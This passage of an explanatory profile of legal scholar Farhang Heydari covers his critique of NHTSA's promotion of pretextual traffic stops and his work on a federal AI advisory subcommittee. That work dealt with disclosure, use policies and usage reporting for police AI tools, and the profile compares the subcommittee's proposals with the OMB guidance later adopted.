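Evidence from Fayetteville, North Carolina, supports him better. Police there shifted from pretextual stops to stops for dangerous driving. Safety stops rose by about 120% and crash outcomes improved, with no significant increase in violent or property crime. This suggests that the reason for a stop matters more than the total number of stops, and fits his complaint that officers looking for drugs spend their time on broken tail lights, which cause few crashes.

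The case against using stops to fight crime rests partly on how rarely police find weapons. They found weapons in 0.1% of stops in North Carolina and confiscated firearms in 0.03% of traffic stops in California. These figures don't rule out deterrence, because a visible patrol might discourage robbers who are never stopped. The Nashville study is more useful here because it tested for deterrence and found no sign of it.

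Heydari acknowledges good evidence that crime falls, at least briefly, when police concentrate on small high-crime areas. DDACTS uses that approach. In Shawnee, robberies and commercial burglaries fell, but assaults and car thefts did not. In Flint, Michigan, stops more than quadrupled from one half-year to the next. Violent crime in the target areas fell by 19%, but an independent analysis could not establish that the programme caused the drop. Police can also focus on high-crime areas without stopping many drivers. One trial he cites found that officers trained to treat people fairly could police such areas effectively while making fewer arrests.

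The harms are hard to measure too, because NHTSA did not encourage police to collect the data. An apparent draft of the agency's official history of DDACTS warned that the method might increase police activity in minority neighbourhoods, but the published version left out that paragraph.

The number of stops NHTSA caused is also hard to estimate. Reported stops in Texas rose from 6.01 million in 2016 to 9.59 million in 2019 as the state expanded DDACTS, but Heydari says better reporting probably explains some of the increase. Departments that already favored traffic stops may have been the most eager to sign up for the training. He accepts that police made pretextual stops long before NHTSA existed and would still make them without its encouragement. The article therefore shows convincingly that a safety agency promoted the tactic for decades with little evidence, but not how much difference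 this made.

### Why nobody stopped it

The history is an example of what happens without front-end accountability. NHTSA gave the police advice and training instead of issuing binding rules, so it did not have to invite public comment. A court hearing one driver's case would not examine the federal programme behind the stop. The Transportation Department's inspector general never audited the programmes.

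Heydari concludes that change would have to come from the Transportation Department's political leaders, whom he had already lobbied. In February 2022 the Policing Project and a coalition of transport groups wrote to the transportation secretary, and Heydari later attended meetings with senior officials, which he discloses in a footnote. The secretary's office indicated that the programmes had received little scrutiny. That September the contract for NHTSA's national network of police liaisons ran out while the agency reconsidered its role. Heydari's part in the campaign is a reason to check his choice of examples, though he reports results that count against his argument.

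### Policing in place of regulation

Heydari argues more broadly that agencies turn to criminal law enforcement when they can't or won't regulate an industry. He says this makes the problem look like the fault of individuals and increases both deregulation and imprisonment. One of his three other examples is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which let the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin claim on its label that the drug's design was "believed to reduce" abuse, with no clinical studies to support it. As addiction spread, FDA officials told Congress about their work with law enforcement against illegal sales.

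The other two examples, which Wendy Wagner summarises in her June 2023 Jotwell review of a draft of the article, come from consumer protection and gun control. The Federal Trade Commission pursued hackers and identity thieves instead of imposing strict security requirements on companies that hold personal data. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) mainly went after people who owned guns illegally and paid less attention to dealers who broke the law.

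These cases don't fit the theory equally well. Unlike NHTSA, the FDA did not fund or train police, so its case is clearer evidence of a failure to regulate than of a turn to policing. The ATF is itself a law enforcement agency, which makes its preference for prosecutions less surprising. Heydari says the pattern is not universal, and four chosen examples can't show how common it is. Wagner likewise asks whether NHTSA is an aberration or "the tip of the iceberg".

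Wagner admired the article and thought it might shock administrative law specialists even more than the criminal law scholars for whom Heydari wrote it. She compares NHTSA to a tube of toothpaste because when courts and politicians squeeze an agency in one place, it bulges out in another. But she puts more of the blame on Congress, which in 1991 told states to improve traffic law enforcement and in 2005 began requiring national enforcement campaigns. On this view, NHTSA was partly following instructions. Heydari agrees that Congress played a clear role, but it did not tell the agency to promote stops as a way to catch drug traffickers.

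Her review wrongly states that 80% of NHTSA's budget goes to traffic enforcement. In the published article, 80% is the share for all programmes aimed at driver behaviour, and only part of that money reaches the police. Heydari roughly estimates that part at 23% of state grants in Florida, 27% in Texas and more than 33% in Virginia.

A February 2024 news story about the government's undercounting of deaths in police chases quoted Heydari and cited the article, according to Vanderbilt Law School. On related topics, he has written *The Federal Government's Role in Local Policing* (2023), with Barry Friedman and Rachel Harmon, and *Rethinking Federal Inducement of Pretext Stops* (2024), which looks beyond NHTSA to other federal policies that encourage such stops.

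### His view of police technology

Heydari accepts police surveillance tools only if they actually make people safer. In his talk at Vanderbilt Law School, he said of surveillance technology and big data, "I think it can be really effective in crime fighting." He told the students that departments should ask whether a product improves safety or merely floods 911 with false alarms and wastes officers' time.

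He judges ordinary police work the same way. In the talk, he complained that departments still measure officers by routine stops and minor arrests rather than by whether harm has fallen. If police gave up these tactics, he said, they would have time for "hard police work", meaning earning residents' trust and gathering information that solves serious crimes. A surveillance tool could help with that work, but it could also produce more stops and alerts for a department to count as success.

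## What did he do on the federal AI advisory subcommittee?

Heydari joined NAIAC's Law Enforcement Subcommittee in 2023, the year he moved to Vanderbilt, and led its working group on process. The group considered questions he knew from the Policing Project: how much the public should know about a police tool, what an agency should do before adopting one, and how to audit its use afterwards. But its proposals were mainly for federal agencies, such as the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), whereas he had previously dealt mostly with city and county forces.

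Congress provided for the subcommittee in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Under the U.S. Code section *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the subcommittee advises on bias, data security, ways to adopt AI while limiting abuse, and legal standards for privacy, civil rights and disability rights. The law specifically requires advice on whether government use of face recognition needs more oversight.

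The subcommittee can only advise. Its proposals go to the full committee, which can send them to the president and the National AI Initiative Office, but neither has to act on them.

NAIAC's *Year 1 Report & Roadmap* (2024) lists ten members with terms from April 2023 to March 2026, although the subcommittee didn't start work until August 2023. Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, chaired the subcommittee. The members included Armando Aguilar, an assistant chief of the Miami police, and Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Anthony Bak was head of AI at Palantir, a data analysis company, and Benji Hutchinson was an executive at Rank One Computing, a face recognition company. Most of the others were academics. Bak and Hutchinson both later voted for usage reports, even though their companies sell the kind of products such disclosure rules would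 cover.

The roadmap sorts police AI by purpose rather than product, because the same tool can raise different problems in different uses. Police might use face recognition to find a trafficking victim, for example, or to scan a crowd. The members also called for clear rules "on the front-end" and strong checks "on the back-end", both Policing Project terms. They listed certification, which Heydari and his colleagues had proposed in 2022, as one possible step before adoption. Heydari seems likely to have influenced these points, but the roadmap was a joint document.

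### Missing entries in the Justice Department's inventory

Since 2020 federal agencies, with some exceptions, have had to publish a list of the ways they use AI, called an AI use case inventory. The Justice Department's list for 2022 filled one page. Its only FBI entry was a system for analysing crime tips, although the FBI had also used face recognition in criminal investigations for almost a decade.

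The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported significant use of face recognition by three other parts of the department, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the ATF and the US Marshals Service. The department didn't list those uses either, or any automated license plate readers. It added a few entries in 2023 but didn't fill these gaps.

GAO found incomplete or inaccurate inventory data at 15 agencies but concluded that the Justice Department had met every requirement. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Sensitive Law Enforcement’* (2024) reports GAO's explanation that the department had classed the missing programmes as "sensitive". Under the rules, the department could make that decision without outside review.

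The rules came from the Federal CIO Council, a group of agencies' chief information officers. An agency could leave out a use that it couldn't release "practically or consistent with applicable law and policy". Accepted reasons included sensitive law enforcement interests.

The subcommittee agreed that police need some secrecy, since operational details can help a suspect escape or put an officer in danger. But the members found it hard to imagine a police tool whose mere existence had to stay secret, and the FBI had itself published a privacy assessment of its face recognition system in 2019. They cited Friedman and Ponomarenko, who distinguish the details of an investigation from the general techniques police use.

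They proposed a "strong presumption in favor of public disclosure". An agency could withhold only information whose release would substantially undermine a current investigation or endanger officers or the public. It would have to record its decision and get approval from its Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for its AI policy.

That approval is a weak safeguard because the Chief AI Officer works for the agency that wants the secrecy. The subcommittee also called for oversight of these decisions but didn't say who should provide it.

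Heydari gave his own reasons in an interview for FedScoop's *AI advisory committee wants law enforcement agencies to rethink use case inventory*. He called the law enforcement inventories "quite thin". He said the public didn't need every detail, but he found it "kind of hard to believe" that merely mentioning face recognition was sensitive, since most people would guess that police use it. He also argued that secrecy creates mistrust between police and communities, and that fuller inventories were "a simple place to start building trust." He offered no evidence that they would build trust, and probably few people outside advocacy groups and the trade press read the inventories. Fuller inventories may do more good by giving those readers something to check.

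### The exception for commercial products

Agencies could also leave out "AI embedded within common commercial products", such as word processors and map software. The rules did not define the phrase further. Private companies buy license plate readers and face recognition software too, so an agency could argue that both were common commercial products. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory by Limiting the ‘Common Commercial Products’* (2024) adds that police could build a predictive model in Microsoft Excel, a very common commercial product.

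The proposed fix was to judge a tool by how the agency uses it, regardless of how easy it is to buy. Autocomplete in an email program could stay off the list, but anything "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" would go on it. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) was then drafting guidance that used these labels. Rights-impacting AI meant systems whose output can significantly affect people's rights, and agencies would have to take extra precautions with them. Heydari told FedScoop that if a tool might affect people's rights or safety, "then we don't care if it's a common commercial product".

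This was probably the easier of the two exceptions to fix. Outsiders can often judge whether a tool affects people's rights, but only the agency has the facts to judge whether a disclosure would harm an investigation.

### Public rules for each tool

NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) recommends that law enforcement agencies write a use policy for every rights-impacting or safety-impacting tool and publish it if the tool belongs in the inventory. An inventory entry shows that an agency has a tool but not what officers may do with it. OMB's draft guidance required agencies to assess risks, train staff and monitor results, but did not explicitly require written rules on use.

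For face recognition, a policy would have to state which crimes officers may use it to investigate and how much evidence they need first. It would also cover whether a supervisor or court must approve a search, who may run one, how long the agency keeps the data and who else may see it. The subcommittee pointed out that police already work from detailed manuals, and that federal grants for body cameras require departments to have policies on the cameras. It hoped that smaller departments would copy good federal policies.

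The roadmap warns about using AI too little, which is the main argument against strict rules. If limits are too tight, police may miss chances to deter crime. They may also fall back on interrogations, eyewitnesses and consent searches, which carry their own risks to civil liberties. Nashville's old police training on consent searches illustrates that last risk.

The recommendation mostly avoids this problem because it leaves the content of the rules to each agency. That also limits its effect, since an agency could comply by adopting a very permissive policy. Agencies also wouldn't have to invite public comment before adopting a policy, so the proposal would not provide full front-end accountability.

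### Annual usage reports

Heydari's working group also proposed annual reports on how often agencies use these tools. The idea came partly from a visit to Miami in early 2024, when members asked police leaders how many times a year they used face recognition. The leaders answered "around 40", according to FedScoop's *How often do law enforcement agencies use high-risk AI?* Bambauer said the figure "really changes the impression", because it did not suggest that police were tracking everyone everywhere. She added that a tool that seems low-risk might look more worrying if the public knew how often police used it.

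The Miami figure was a spoken answer from the department where Aguilar, a subcommittee member, was assistant chief, and it doesn't show whether the searches identified the right people. Still, the public can learn a lot from a single number like this that it couldn't learn from an inventory entry.

NAIAC's *Require Public Summary Reporting on Use of High-Risk AI* (2024) sets out what each report should contain. Agencies would give the number of uses, their purposes, the kinds of staff involved and the annual cost, including any grants and private donations. They would also report when they used a tool on behalf of another agency. For face recognition, they would break down searches by type of crime and image source. For gunshot detection, they would give the area covered, the number of alerts and the investigations that followed.

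The gunshot figures would have helped answer the question that the Policing Project's ShotSpotter audit left open, since a system that produces thousands of alerts but few investigations may not be worth its cost. The face recognition figures would be less revealing, because the suggested minimum doesn't include wrong matches or mistaken arrests.

Agencies might object to the extra paperwork. Bak said that their computer systems "should be able to produce these statistics very easily", and that the figures would expose an agency that claimed to use a tool only for certain crimes but used it for many more. Hutchinson agreed that the reports would not be technically complex but expected trouble getting federal, state and local bodies to count in the same way. To address this, the subcommittee borrowed the crime categories that police already use when they report offences to the FBI. Both men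 worked for technology companies, which gave them expertise in judging the workload but also a stake in the matter.

### The April 2024 votes

The subcommittee voted on the usage reports on 5 April 2024. NAIAC's *Law Enforcement Subcommittee Meeting Minutes* (2024) record six members in favour, including Heydari, and three absent, including Bhandari, the ACLU's member. The tally was the same in all seven votes that day. The full committee's recommendation is dated May 2024.

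Heydari also voted for a field testing checklist from Bambauer's group on performance and bias. Federal guidance required agencies to test high-risk AI in real conditions but set no standard method. Agencies use the checklist to describe the tool and its limits, assess its likely impact, and choose a test and measures of success. The subcommittee wanted agencies to publish their plans and results even if they decided not to use the tool. It also asked for money and research support for state and local police, and did not adopt an option to require testing without providing resources.

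According to FedScoop's *Law enforcement agencies need standardized AI field testing, presidential advisers say*, the full committee approved the findings unanimously. Bambauer had expected Miami's police to see testing as a burden, but they told her a study in their real-time crime centre "wasn't onerous".

### What the White House adopted

OMB finished its guidance in March 2024. Under that guidance, many police tools counted as rights-impacting unless an agency showed otherwise. Biometric Update reports that these tools included license plate readers, gunshot detection, crime forecasting and biometric identification such as face matching.

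*Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), which OMB issued in August, made the bigger change to the inventories. OMB revised the guidance again in 2025. The table compares both versions with what the subcommittee wanted.

| Proposal | 2024 inventory rules | 2025 inventory rules |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the "sensitive" exception | Agencies may withhold only what law or policy prevents them from releasing, and must give a reason | Same limit, but no instruction to give a reason |
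| Narrow the commercial products exception | Exception removed | Agencies may group routine uses but must list high-impact ones individually |
| Publish a use policy for each tool | Not required | Not required |
| Publish annual usage figures | Not required | Not required |
| Publish field test plans and results | Agencies answer a question about testing | Agencies answer a question about testing |

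The subcommittee got most of what it wanted on the inventory exceptions but nothing on use policies or usage figures. The field testing proposal came out in September 2024, too late for that year's rules.

Even for the "sensitive" exception, OMB relied on existing law instead of the subcommittee's test. That law includes the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which protect some investigative techniques as well as current cases. But OMB ruled out embarrassment as a reason for secrecy and told agencies to withhold only the protected details of an entry and publish the rest.

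Policing Project's *White House AI Policy* (2024) said the change "appears to close a loophole" that the Justice Department had exploited for years. The Project had an interest in the result, as did Heydari, who has remained connected with the Project. It is uncertain how much the subcommittee contributed. The changes closely follow its advice, but other groups were also pressing OMB. The ACLU warned that exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information could undermine the March guidance. According to OMB (2024), some public comments on the draft raised a related fear that agencies would use the national security exemption to shield police AI.

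President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI in January 2025, and OMB replaced the 2024 guidance that April. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found more continuity than change. OMB merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting labels into one, "high-impact AI", and kept the requirements for testing, impact assessments and monitoring. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

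OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 routine uses collectively, including unlocking a phone with face recognition. An agency that uses face recognition to identify a suspect would have to list that use separately if it counts as high-impact. This is very close to the subcommittee's idea that purpose should matter more than product.

### What the Justice Department lists now

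The Justice Department's *AI Inventory* lists 241 entries for 2024, a 1,507% increase that implies about 15 entries in 2023. The department says it preferred to release part of a sensitive entry rather than withhold it entirely. For 2025 it listed 315 uses and rated 114 of them high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. Some of the growth must come from new tools, not only from greater openness.

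The list now includes face recognition. In 2024, the Marshals Service first reported using Clearview AI, which matches faces against billions of images taken from the internet. It has also listed Amazon's Rekognition, which it is still developing or buying, to help find duplicate prisoner records. Listing the tool before it is in use gives the public notice, an early step towards front-end accountability. But the Marshals left every question about risk management blank. FedScoop's account doesn't mention license plate readers, so it is unclear whether the department has closed that gap.

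The FBI's inventory entries rose from 19 to 50 in a year. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* identified three clearly labelled face recognition tools, all with 2025 start dates, even though the bureau had reportedly used the technology for years. When the inventory came out in early 2026, the FBI had not completed the required risk management steps for any of its deployed high-impact tools. Many descriptions are too vague to be much use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the department describes the output of one FBI tool only as "text". OMB still does not require agencies to publish a use policy or a usage count, either of which would be far more informative.

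### The subcommittee after January 2025

The full committee met on 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump took office, MeriTalk reports. It approved ten priorities for the new administration, with law enforcement among the subjects, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*.

There is no sign that the Law Enforcement Subcommittee has met since then. It still exists in law, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which provides staff support for the committee, is accepting nominations for both the committee and the subcommittee. But as of July 2026, NIST's page *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* showed no scheduled meetings. Heydari's listed term ended in March 2026, and the page doesn't show whether he was reappointed or replaced because NIST gives out the names of current members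 only on request.
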